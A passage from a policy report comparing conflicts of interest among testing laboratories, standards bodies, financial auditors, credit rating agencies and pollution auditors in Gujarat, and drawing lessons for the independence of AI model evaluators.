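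More than ten laboratories had recognition by 1995, and Intertek's *Testing and Certification in North America* (2020) counted 19 in January 2020. Compliance Engineering reported that prices and waiting times had fallen, though it gave no figures. The competitors that open recognition brought in lacked UL's reputation, and UL still held at least 80% of the market for certifying electrical appliances and equipment in 1995, seven years after the rule.

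OSHA also used its power to remove a laboratory in 2008, when it withdrew recognition from Applied Research Laboratories (ISHN, *OSHA revokes ARL's status as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory*, 2008). These figures and events don't show whether workplaces became safer. OSHA expected safety to stay the same while prices fell, and a count of laboratories doesn't test that prediction.

### Separating the standards from the tests

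UL's standards work and its testing now belong to different organizations. UL Standards & Engagement, a nonprofit, writes standards, and UL Solutions, a company that went public in 2024, tests and certifies products. UL Solutions' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports more than 14,500 employees and 80,000 customers. The company also has an interest in AI, since one of its staff helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*.

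The nonprofit still controls the company. It holds all of a class of shares with ten votes each, which gave it 98.4% of the votes after the first public offering, according to UL Solutions. It was due to have 96.0% after a later offering, which would mean owning about 71% of the company if all its shares were of that class.

A standard that requires more testing could therefore still benefit the organization that writes it, through dividends and the value of its shares. The people who draft standards no longer work for the business that sells the tests, which should weaken the everyday temptation to help it. The separation also gives outsiders two sets of accounts to examine. But the ownership tie leaves the financial conflict largely in place, and there is little evidence on whether the standards have changed as a result of the separation. Competitors probably gained more from being able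 to use UL's standards, which was possible long before the 2024 share sale, than from the separation.

An AI evaluator could copy this arrangement by moving its standards work into a sister organization, but that would accomplish little if the sister organization depended on the evaluator's income. AVERI comes closer to a real separation because it proposes audit standards without selling audits.

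### A question for the boiler committee

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is a nonprofit that published more than 400 codes and standards, mostly through volunteers from industry and government. Its codes were only advisory, but 46 states had adopted its Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982). A manufacturer whose product didn't meet the code was therefore at a great disadvantage.

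One part of the code covered devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low, since a boiler without enough water can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the mid-1960s a small company, Hydrolevel, introduced a version with a short time delay, which prevented needless shutdowns when surging and bubbling made the water level seem to dip for a moment. In early 1971, Hydrolevel won an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, from McDonnell & Miller.

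John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that wrote and interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, an executive at a boiler insurance company. James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it.

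ASME's staff forwarded the letter, as usual, to the subcommittee's chairman, Hardin, who had helped write the question. Hardin wrote the reply. ASME's procedures let him do so without consulting the subcommittee, as long as he treated the reply as "unofficial". A full-time ASME employee signed it without checking its accuracy, and it went out on the society's stationery in April 1971. The reply warned that with a time delay there was "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level.

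That conclusion didn't follow from the code, which required the device to cut off the fuel by the time the water reached a certain line. If the water fell one centimetre a minute and the device waited one minute (both numbers are invented), a sensor two centimetres above the line would cut off the fuel while the water was still one centimetre above it. McDonnell & Miller still told its salesmen to say that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

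Hydrolevel learned of the letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. In June 1972, ASME's main boiler committee replied that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it "confirmed the intent" of the earlier letter and added a warning that James had suggested. Hydrolevel continued to lose sales. After the Wall Street Journal reported the dispute in 1974, ASME investigated, failed to discover James's role in the original letter, and concluded that its officials had acted properly. James's role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 1975. Hydrolevel sued within months, and before the trial it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

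James's influence seems to have been part of a longer strategy. In November 1973, a McDonnell & Miller executive recommended keeping him because he was skilled at getting code-writing bodies to "legislate" in the company's favour. The executive linked this strategy to the company's market share of more than 70%. Outsiders rarely see such direct evidence of motive, and none has emerged in the AI cases.

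### Why ASME itself was liable

ASME argued that it shouldn't have to pay for the acts of volunteers who were serving their own interests. It said it had not approved the scheme or gained anything from it. The Supreme Court ruled against ASME 6–3 in May 1982.

Five of the six relied on apparent authority, a doctrine under which an organization can be liable for what its agents do if it has led outsiders to believe that they speak for it. Hardin's opinion could hurt Hydrolevel only because it appeared to come from ASME. The majority also thought that only ASME could take systematic steps to prevent similar abuses. If ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would be better off not knowing what its committees did. Its nonprofit status did not protect it, since the codes brought it fees, prestige and influence.

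Chief Justice Warren Burger reached the same result on a narrower ground. The trial jury had been told to find ASME liable only if ASME had approved its agents' conduct or the agents had acted in its interests. Because the jury found ASME liable under those instructions, Burger saw no need for a general rule. Justice Lewis Powell dissented, calling the majority's theory unprecedented for a nonprofit. ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and he warned that it might stop answering them.

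Powell also objected to who would pay. The companies behind the scheme had settled for $800,000 in total, while the trial court had ordered ASME to pay about $7.5 million, or about 60% of its yearly budget, under a law that triples damages. An appeals court found the award excessive and ordered a new calculation, but even a much smaller sum could ruin an organization the size of most AI evaluators.

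The ruling leaves room for honest disagreement. The majority noted that the case didn't involve a good-faith interpretation reasonably supported by health or safety concerns. An evaluators' forum that declared a rival's test inadequate and gave sound technical reasons would be in a much stronger position than ASME, even if its members gained business as a result.

### Balanced committees and published answers

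Standards bodies often try to prevent this kind of abuse by balancing their committees. According to the American Society of Civil Engineers article *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011), people with a stake may ethically take part if the committee balances the interested parties and everyone discloses their interests and acts in good faith. OSHA's 1988 rule also gave preference to standards whose writers had considered the views of industry, users, consumers and public officials.

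The Hydrolevel case suggests that a balanced membership list isn't enough. The subcommittee's leadership might have looked balanced, with one leader from a manufacturer and one from an insurer, but the conglomerate ITT owned a controlling interest in Hardin's insurance company and bought McDonnell & Miller within the year. Even a balanced subcommittee couldn't have stopped a chairman who was free to answer on his own. When the main committee considered the matter, it said that time delays were allowed, which is some evidence that wider review helps. But it did so more than a year late, and it let James add his warning.

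During the lawsuit, ASME began publishing all written questions about its codes, together with its answers. The majority attributed this change to the suit. In a few cases, a review found technical errors, and ASME issued corrections. The threat of liability therefore changed at least one organization's behavior, and ASME kept answering questions despite Powell's fears. The ruling also influenced OSHA's approach to laboratories. At the 1984 hearing, David Swankin, a consumer-affairs lawyer, cited it when he argued for fair complaint procedures, and OSHA made them a condition of recognition.

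Groups such as the AI Evaluator Forum could easily publish their interpretations. If a developer asked whether a newcomer's test satisfied AEF-1, for example, every evaluator could read and challenge the answer. But publication alone might not have exposed James and Hardin, because other people had signed both letters. The forum would also need to name whoever drafted the question and the answer, and say who employed them.

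## Financial auditing from 1933 to the PCAOB

Unlike UL and ASME, which wrote standards for other companies' products, American accountants wrote the standards for their own audits. They did so for almost seventy years after Congress began to require independent audits of companies that sell securities to the public. In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress took that power away from them and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to write auditing standards and inspect the auditors.

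### Arthur Carter and the 1933 requirement

The stock market crash of 1929 led Congress to demand more reliable information from companies selling securities. Early drafts of the Securities Act of 1933 called for an audit only if a company's figures looked doubtful, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards Setting*. The bill that reached the Senate Banking Committee would have given audits to government auditors.

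Colonel Arthur Carter asked the committee to give the auditing to private accountants instead of the government. He was president of the New York State Society of Certified Public Accountants and managing partner of Haskins & Sells, now Deloitte, according to the American Accounting Association's *Arthur Hazelton Carter*. He told the senators that independent accountants already audited 85% of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange and could do the job more cheaply than the government. When a senator suggested hiring five or six hundred accountants, Carter doubted that good ones would leave private practice and said Washington would need more buildings to house them. He answered "Our conscience" when Senator Barkley asked who audited the auditors.

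The final act required the approval of "an independent public or certified accountant", which the SEC Historical Society's *431 Days* describes as a boon for the profession. Historians disagree about how much credit Carter deserves. Wiesen's *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors* (1978) concluded that he significantly influenced the committee's decision to drop government auditors. But the senators knew very little about auditing and wanted to move on. They needed to hear the 85% figure twice, and the chairman hurried Carter along after fewer than eight pages of testimony. Carter was also arguing against a weak plan, because the senators had intended to fund government audits from registration fees, which would have paid for only very limited checks.

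Doron (2011), in *I Ask the Profession to Stand Still*, calls the effect of Carter's testimony unclear. Accountants had two rival national bodies, and Carter apparently testified on his own initiative. James Landis, the act's chief author, later recalled that George May of Price Waterhouse, the profession's best-known figure, had opposed the audit requirement. Accountants had reason to be nervous, because the act let investors sue them for negligence, whereas previously they had usually been liable only to the client for careless mistakes. A profession writing the law for its own benefit would probably not have included that clause.

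Wiesen identifies Huston Thompson, who helped draft the bill and defended it before the committee, as a lawyer for the American Institute of Accountants. Yet the bill assigned the audits to the government, so his tie to the profession doesn't seem to have won accountants the work. Carter probably did help decide who would perform the audits, but he owed much of his success to the senators' haste.

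The requirement also brought accountants limited new business, because most public companies already had auditors. *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act* (Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues, 2021) studied the annual reports of 1,528 companies and found that about 80% of public companies had auditors in 1933, up from less than 30% in 1900. A second act in 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and extended the requirement to annual reports, which raised the share by at most eight percentage points. The researchers found no significant change in market value, or in how easily investors could trade shares, for companies that had to hire an auditor compared with those that already had one. The comparison could miss a rise in trust across the whole market, though the researchers thought a large one unlikely.

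The senators barely discussed independence, according to Wiesen. Government auditors would have stopped companies from paying their auditors directly. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Reforms of the Auditing Profession* (2018) points out that government employees examine banks, so the government could in principle have done such work. But bank examinations had not been very effective before 1933, and the committee apparently didn't study them.

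### How accountants kept the standards

Congress gave the SEC authority over company accounts and, on most readings, over auditing too, but the SEC at first did not use its auditing powers. Bourveau and colleagues attribute this to lobbying by prominent auditors and to officials' limited expertise. The two accounting bodies had sent representatives to Washington to help write the detailed regulations under the 1933 act. Robert Healy, an SEC commissioner, recalled in 1937 that officials had struggled even to find a definition of "audit".

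In the late 1930s, a fraud at the drug company McKesson & Robbins revealed how little an audit had to include. The company's accounts listed inventory and customers that did not exist. Its auditors hadn't inspected the inventory or written to the customers to confirm what they owed. The SEC found that the profession generally recommended both checks but required neither. The SEC then let accountants make the checks standard practice themselves. The profession's national body, later called the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, continued to write auditing standards until the reforms of 2002.

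It also organized the main check on audit quality, a system in which the large firms reviewed each other. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen in 2001. At the start of January 2002, a month after its client Enron filed for bankruptcy, Andersen announced that it had passed the review.

### Andersen's fees from Enron

Enron used partnerships, some of them run by its chief financial officer, to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Its auditor, Andersen, approved those accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other services.

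That was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have survived losing Enron. The Houston office and the partner in charge of the account had far more to lose. Andersen partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, and one of them noted afterwards that the fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year. Weeks later, Andersen took Carl Bass off Enron matters after the company complained about him. Bass was an in-house specialist who had objected to some of Enron's accounting.

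The consulting fees may not have caused the failure. The $25 million audit fee was reason enough to keep the client happy, and studies of other companies from the period don't show a consistent link between consulting fees and poor audits. But consulting gave Enron a way to reward or punish its auditor without changing the audit contract. Anthropic could use its other business with Accenture in the same way.

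In June 2002, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had almost ceased to exist.

### The remedies of 2002

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after a second large accounting scandal at the telecommunications company WorldCom. The act changed who supervised auditors, what else they could sell and who hired them:

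- **Oversight board.** Firms that audit public companies must register with the PCAOB, which writes auditing standards, inspects firms and can discipline them. The SEC appoints the board's five members and approves its budget and standards.
- **Limit on accountants.** Exactly two of the five members must be, or have been, certified public accountants. If one of them chairs the board, that person must have been out of practice for at least five years.
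- **Other services.** An auditor may not sell the same client bookkeeping, financial software design, valuations, internal auditing or several other services. It may still give tax advice if the client's audit committee approves.
- **Rotation.** The partner leading an audit and the partner reviewing it must hand over after five years, though the company can keep the same firm.
- **Appointment.** A committee of independent directors, not the managers whose accounts are under examination, hires the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work.
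- **Moves between employers.** A firm can't audit a company for a year if one of the company's top finance executives has just come from that audit.

Companies still pay their auditors. They also fund the PCAOB through a levy that doesn't depend on what its inspectors find. In 2003 the PCAOB adopted the profession's existing auditing standards as a temporary measure, so rules written by accountants stayed in force for years after the profession lost the power to set them.

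The board also had no authority at first over the auditors of brokerages such as Bernard Madoff's. A two-person firm approved the accounts of his fraudulent investment business for at least 17 years. Congress extended the board's authority to brokers' auditors in 2010, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Expanding Mandate*.

### Whether audits improved

Every year, PCAOB staff inspect audit firms with at least 100 public clients, and they inspect smaller firms at least every three years. They look at how the firm trains and pays its partners, and they examine 50 to 60 individual audits at each of the four largest firms, according to Mondaq's *What Directors Should Be Asking About The Audit And The Auditors Now*. They choose risky audits rather than a random sample, so the results don't measure the quality of the average audit. A serious finding means that the auditor signed without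 enough evidence, though the company's accounts may still have been correct.

In the 2023 inspections, PCAOB staff made serious findings in 26% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms. The figure fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. George Kramer, who was a lawyer at the board for 12 years, doubts the latest drop in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 rate would have been 14% to 17%. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year, which Kramer considers far too large a change to be chance. The board had published a study explaining the previous year's improvement, but it did not publish one for the latest drop.

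Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings that the inspectors had proposed. He admits that this is speculation, because the law keeps firms' challenges to draft reports secret. The firms may instead have improved a great deal. Company directors on audit committees can ask their auditors what changed between the draft and the final report, but the public can't.

Academic studies give better evidence than the inspection rates. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies according to whether their home countries allowed PCAOB inspections. Auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that investors reacted more strongly to earnings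 announcements after the inspection system began, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. Neither study can rule out every other cause, but together with the weak effect of the 1934 mandate, they suggest that inspecting auditors did more good than requiring audits.

KPMG, another of the four largest firms, cheated on its PCAOB inspections by using leaked plans. After poor inspection results, it hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB's staff in 2015, and he brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the inspectors planned to examine. Over the next two years, two other PCAOB employees leaked more plans. One soon joined KPMG, and the other hoped to. KPMG staff used this information to review and improve the paperwork for those audits before the inspectors arrived. The scheme ended in 2017, when a KPMG partner who had been warned of an inspection reported it. The firm told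 the regulators, dismissed several partners, and in 2019 paid $50 million to settle SEC charges that also covered cheating on internal training exams.

The limit on accountants could not have prevented the leaks, since it applies to the five board members, not the staff. Inspectors need to know how audits work, and many learn it at the firms they later inspect. A one- or two-year ban on joining an inspected firm would have made leaking less tempting, but it would also have made inspectors harder to recruit.

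### A weaker board by December 2026

The PCAOB's independence from politicians has proved less secure than its independence from accountants. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld the board's existence but struck down the rule that its members could be dismissed only for good cause. The SEC has since been able to replace them at will.

The House voted in 2025 to abolish the PCAOB as part of a tax bill, but CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate’s Nonpartisan Referee* reports that the Senate's nonpartisan rules adviser blocked the clause. In January 2026 the SEC cut the board's budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, and the chair's pay by 52%, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). The SEC also appointed four new board members that month. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent forty years at Ernst & Young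 before retiring in 2019, according to Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026).

Logothetis retired early enough to satisfy the five-year rule. But the SEC's chief accountant is also a former Ernst & Young partner, and Kramer wants to know whether either man took part in decisions about the firm's 2025 inspection. Logothetis has since proposed using audit firms' own assessments to help decide which clients need closer inspection, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). This could direct inspectors to problems sooner, and he thinks it might let them examine more audits, but it could also let a firm steer inspectors away from its weakest work.

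Another abolition bill is now before the House. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9329* (2026) would close the board two years after enactment and move its work to an SEC office run by the agency's chief accountant. The limit of two accountants on the five-member board would no longer apply. The new inspection clause requires a "continuing program" but sets no minimum frequency and doesn't mention public reports. A House committee approved the bill by 28 votes to 23, according to Modern Action's *SEC Reform and Restructuring Act*. The bill reached the House calendar on 3 September, according to FastDemocracy's *SEC Reform and Restructuring Act* (2026).

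Supporters of a merger have a reasonable case that one regulator could do the work of two. Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group* reports that the SEC has also been recruiting a separate enforcement team for auditors, so it doesn't appear to be giving up oversight of them. Six former PCAOB members told legislators in 2025 that abolition would be a mistake because inspections had significantly improved audits, according to Thomson Reuters' *Chair Atkins*. The board continues to work for now, and in November it proposed changes to an auditing standard, with comments due by 4 January 2027, according to Legal 500's *PCAOB Proposes Update Rules Related To Auditor Comfort Letters* (2026).

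### What carries over to AI

By 2002 accountants had detailed rules for keeping and checking accounts, so PCAOB inspectors could compare an audit with a standard. AI evaluators have no equivalent rules, and they haven't agreed how hard to try to draw out a dangerous ability or what score should stop a release. In this respect their field is closer to accounting in 1933, when generally accepted accounting principles were, in a phrase Wiesen quotes, "a myth rather than a reality". Congress required audits anyway, and the rules followed over several decades.

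Legislators could therefore require AI audits before the standards are ready, but they should expect whoever writes the standards in the meantime to keep that role for a long time. A board like the one Brundage and colleagues propose for AI could begin by checking simpler things, such as whether an evaluator tested the version it named, kept proper records and disclosed who paid.

Financial auditors also have many more clients than AI auditors do. Bourveau and colleagues found that companies before 1934 tended to choose auditors with many clients and no dominant one, which they treat as a sign of independence. An auditor with 500 equal clients loses only 0.2% of its income if one leaves, but an AI auditor has only a handful of developers to work for. Enron shows that even a large firm can give in to one client when its partners depend on that client, so an AI auditor would need to protect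 both the firm and its staff from depending on one developer. For example, it could keep staff pay from depending on whether a developer renews its contract.

Inspection would be easier with so few developers, however. If ten developers needed an audit each year, inspectors could examine all ten audits, and nobody could gain by stealing a list of those selected for inspection. But the inspectors would have to come from the same few hundred specialists as the auditors, so it would be harder to prevent people from trading information for jobs, as happened at KPMG.

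The biggest difference between financial auditors and AI evaluators is their power to get information. A public company must file audited accounts, and an auditor that can't see the books can refuse to approve them. The company would then fail to meet its legal duty, so it usually hands over the documents. An AI evaluator that is denied access can usually only complain, and the developer can release the model anyway. Starting in 2028, Illinois law will give AI auditors a right to relevant material, but it doesn't make a release depend on their approval. Requiring that approval would give evaluators leverage much closer to a financial auditor's. It would also let a mistaken or overcautious evaluator block a useful product, so developers would need a quick way to appeal.

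The limits on other services would transfer easily, because a legislature can list what an evaluator may not sell to a developer it tests. California's AB 1405 already stops auditors from checking systems they designed. Rotation would be harder to transfer, because an evaluator with 20 staff may have only one team that understands a particular risk, whereas Deloitte can replace one partner with another.

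Having independent directors appoint the assessor would be the easiest remedy to copy. Companies that signed the White House accord have already promised to create an independent board committee, but only to receive the assessor's reports. They could also let that committee choose the assessor, set its fee and decide whether to replace it. This would take those decisions away from executives who want to release a model, although the committee would still not be independent of the company.

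## Credit ratings and pollution audits: what happens when the tested party pays

AI testing laws are too new to show how evaluators behave once the law guarantees them work. Credit rating agencies have had such a guarantee since the 1930s, when American financial rules began relying on their ratings. A randomized trial with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat also provides good evidence on what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their own auditors.

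### How ratings became part of the law

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Moody's scale runs from Aaa (safest) to C. Bonds rated Baa or above are "investment grade", and those below are "speculative". John Moody published the first ratings in 1909, and investors paid for them by buying his manuals. Between 1968 and 1974, the main agencies switched to charging the companies that issued the bonds, perhaps because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share a manual without paying.

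Banks already had to follow ratings by then, because in 1936 the US Treasury had barred them from buying bonds that "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative. In June 1975 the SEC went further with a new rule on how much capital brokers must hold. The rule treated highly rated bonds more favourably, but counted only ratings from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". Without a limit of this kind, a broker could have set up a friendly agency to rate its own investments highly.

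The SEC recognized Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch immediately, and published no criteria for recognizing others. A newcomer had to be nationally known already, which was hard while its ratings didn't count. OSHA's undefined phrase "nationally recognized" had put UL's rivals in the same position. The SEC admitted only four more agencies over the next 25 years. Mergers absorbed all four, leaving only the original three at the end of 2000, according to the economist Lawrence White's 2009 testimony to the Senate Banking Committee.

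There is no known evidence that the agencies wrote or requested the 1975 rule. Thomas McGuire, a senior Moody's executive, even complained in 1995 that using ratings in regulation was a "chronic sickness" affecting his business.

### Selling permission as well as information

When legal rules depend on a credit rating, the rating can be valuable even to a buyer who doesn't believe it. Under later American bank rules, a bank needed capital equal to 4% of its mortgages but only 1.6% of its mortgage securities rated AA or better, according to the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets. On $100 million of securities, the higher rating would reduce the required capital from $4 million to $1.6 million, freeing $2.4 million for other uses whether or not the securities were safe.

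Partnoy (1999) called this benefit a "regulatory license" in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*. He argued that agencies had shifted from selling information about borrowers to the more lucrative business of selling access to legal privileges. This would explain why they prospered from the mid-1970s even though, in his view, their ratings were becoming less informative. It would also mean that agencies lost less business for poor work, since a company that needed a rating for legal reasons would still have to buy one from a recognized agency.

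Other scholars thought that agencies prospered because investors trusted them, and that an agency would lose this trust if it became too generous. They could point out that highly rated bonds default less often than poorly rated ones. The two explanations are compatible, because an agency can sell both information and regulatory permission. In *Tiebreaker Certification and Multiple Credit Ratings*, Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann found that when companies bought ratings beyond those they already had, the extra ratings mattered mainly for regulatory purposes and added little information about the borrower. That supports Partnoy's explanation for the extra ratings, but it doesn't show that a company's first rating is equally uninformative.

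### Moody's ratings before and after 1975

If the 1975 rule weakened the agencies' incentive to be accurate, a Baa rating from 1976 should have been less reliable than one from 1974. Behr, Kisgen and Taillard (2014) tested this with Moody's records in *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?* They compared bonds that had a Moody's rating at the end of May 1975 with new bonds that Moody's rated between July 1975 and December 1978. They counted defaults in both groups until the end of 1987, so that both faced the recession of the early 1980s.

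About 2.2% of the earlier bonds defaulted, and the default rate for the later group was 4.3 percentage points higher. The gap was somewhat smaller when the researchers compared bonds with the same rating. A generous rating is worth the most to a borrower at Baa, the lowest investment grade. The paper's published version, *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?* (2018), reports that companies initially rated Baa were 19% more likely to fall to speculative grade if Moody's had rated them after the rule.

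Moody's ratings had become too generous, but they still ranked companies in the right order, so a Baa bond remained safer than a Ba bond. Defaults rose more among small companies, whose failures attract less attention and do less damage to an agency's reputation. Concern for its reputation therefore seems to have limited how much Moody's inflated its ratings.

Behr and his co-authors tried to rule out other causes. They split the 42 months before the rule into two halves and found no similar rise in defaults from one half to the next. They did the same with the 42 months after the rule and found no significant rise. The effect remained when they left out ratings from the oil shock and recession of 1974 and early 1975.

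The study still can't prove that the rule caused the change. It covers one agency and has no comparison group that the rule left alone, so anything else that changed in the bond market in mid-1975 could have contributed. The earlier group also included older bonds that had already survived for some time. Among ratings that Moody's had assigned or changed in the previous 42 months, the gap shrank to 2.8 percentage points but remained statistically significant. The SEC also gave ratings more legal weight and kept competitors out at the same time, and the study can't separate the effects. A law that required AI testing but admitted any competent evaluator would copy only the first of these changes.

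### Does it matter who pays the agency?

Moody's had charged bond issuers since 1970, so the 1975 comparison provides little evidence about the effect of who pays. S&P's switch to charging issuers in 1974 provides better evidence. Behr and colleagues cite a study by Jiang, Stanford and Xie, who found that S&P's ratings then rose to the level of Moody's. This suggests that agencies give higher ratings when the rated company pays them, even without a new legal privilege.

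Egan-Jones, by contrast, gained the privilege but continued to charge investors. Another study they cite found no decline in the quality of its ratings after the SEC recognized it. Investors who buy ratings want to know about trouble early, so Egan-Jones had good reason to stay accurate. One small agency is weak evidence, but together with the S&P case it suggests that a legal requirement is most harmful when the tested party also picks and pays the tester. All the American AI measures of 2026 leave the developer to pick and pay the tester.

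### What Dodd-Frank changed

Before the 2007–08 financial crisis, the rating agencies gave very high ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages. When those securities failed, Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required federal regulators to replace references to ratings in their rules with other measures of credit risk. This was close to the remedy Partnoy had proposed in 1999. After the crisis, he told the SEC that inaccurate ratings were only symptoms and that the underlying disease was overdependence on ratings. The act also exposed the rating agencies to more lawsuits and created an Office of Credit Ratings to inspect them.

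In *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, Partnoy (2017) found that regulators had not removed all references to ratings from their rules and that financial institutions continued to follow ratings mechanically. He also accused the SEC of undoing much of the rating agencies' new legal liability. The Office of Credit Ratings found many failures in its annual inspections but didn't identify the agencies responsible, so their reputations didn't suffer. Partnoy had criticized the agencies for almost two decades by then, and others may judge the reforms more kindly, but the references plainly proved hard to remove.

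The threat of punishment may also have made ratings less accurate by making agencies too cautious. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, by Valentin Dimitrov and two other economists at Rutgers Business School, examined corporate bond ratings from 2006 to 2012 and concluded that it did, according to *Fed Regs Fail* (2015), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason. The financial crisis falls in the middle of those years, so it is hard to separate the effect of the law from the effect of the agencies' embarrassment. The study is also a poor test of Partnoy's remedy, since the agencies' fear of penalties came from a different part of the act and many references to ratings were still in place.

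AI evaluators could respond to heavy penalties in the same way. If a law punished them for missing a danger but never for raising a false alarm, they could protect themselves by calling every model dangerous. Developers and regulators would then learn little from their reports. A fairer rule would penalize careless or dishonest testing, whatever the result.

Partnoy preferred to replace ratings with credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand for holding a risky bond. No market sets a comparable price for the danger of an AI model, so a legislature that wrote a particular evaluator's test into law would have even more trouble removing it than financial regulators had removing ratings.

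### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 a court order has required heavily polluting factories in Gujarat to hire private auditors to measure their pollution three times a year and report it to the state regulator. The court included safeguards that would look strong in an AI law. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But each factory chose and paid its auditor.

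*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about $480 on average for an audit. Taking and analysing the required samples cost much more, about $800 for a typical textile plant. Auditors were apparently skipping some measurements and making up the results.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial that covered all 473 eligible plants around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

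- **Assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- **Payment.** Auditors received a fixed fee of about $900 from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Bonus.** In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received $1,050 an audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

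Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. At those plants, auditors reported that 7% of readings for particles in chimney smoke exceeded the legal limit, but 59% of the back-check readings did. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

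| Result | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Audit readings for smoke particles just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. They were still not entirely honest, since their readings for smoke particles clustered below the limit more than the back-check readings did.

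Some audit firms in Gujarat worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the researchers had assigned them. The improvement therefore came from changed incentives, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Debates about the independence of AI evaluators often focus on the character of their staff. A sincere commitment to safety may help an evaluator resist pressure, but the Gujarat evidence suggests that incentives matter too.

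Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants and falls to 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the reductions came mainly from the worst polluters.

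The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator ordered or threatened closure, or cut off utilities, in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. An accurate report was therefore much riskier for the dirtiest plants than for those slightly over the limit.

### What the package can't tell

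The trial tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The sample of 473 plants was too small to test each change separately. The researchers also expected some changes to fail on their own. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor, and an auditor could keep a higher fee without doing more work. Without outside assignment, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency, because plants would hire it again.

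There is some evidence about the effects of individual parts of the new system. When the bonus began in January, reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which suggests that the bonus improved accuracy. There was no such jump at plants under the old system, which had no bonus. But the researchers didn't assign the bonus at random, and something else could have changed that month. They also found tentative signs that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system after a back-check of one of their clients.

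India has since adopted part of the idea nationally. Its environment ministry issued audit rules on 29 August 2025, according to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. The rules require auditors to be assigned at random, according to an extract published by TaxTMI, an Indian legal information website. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India also needs pooled fees so that companies stop paying their auditors directly. The Gujarat results can't show whether random assignment will work without pooled fees.

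The trial's fees were paid from money raised for the study, so the plants under the new system paid nothing for their audits. The trial therefore didn't test whether companies would accept a compulsory levy like the one Kalkar and colleagues propose for AI, or whether they would lobby to weaken it.

### Ratings, back-checks and AI models

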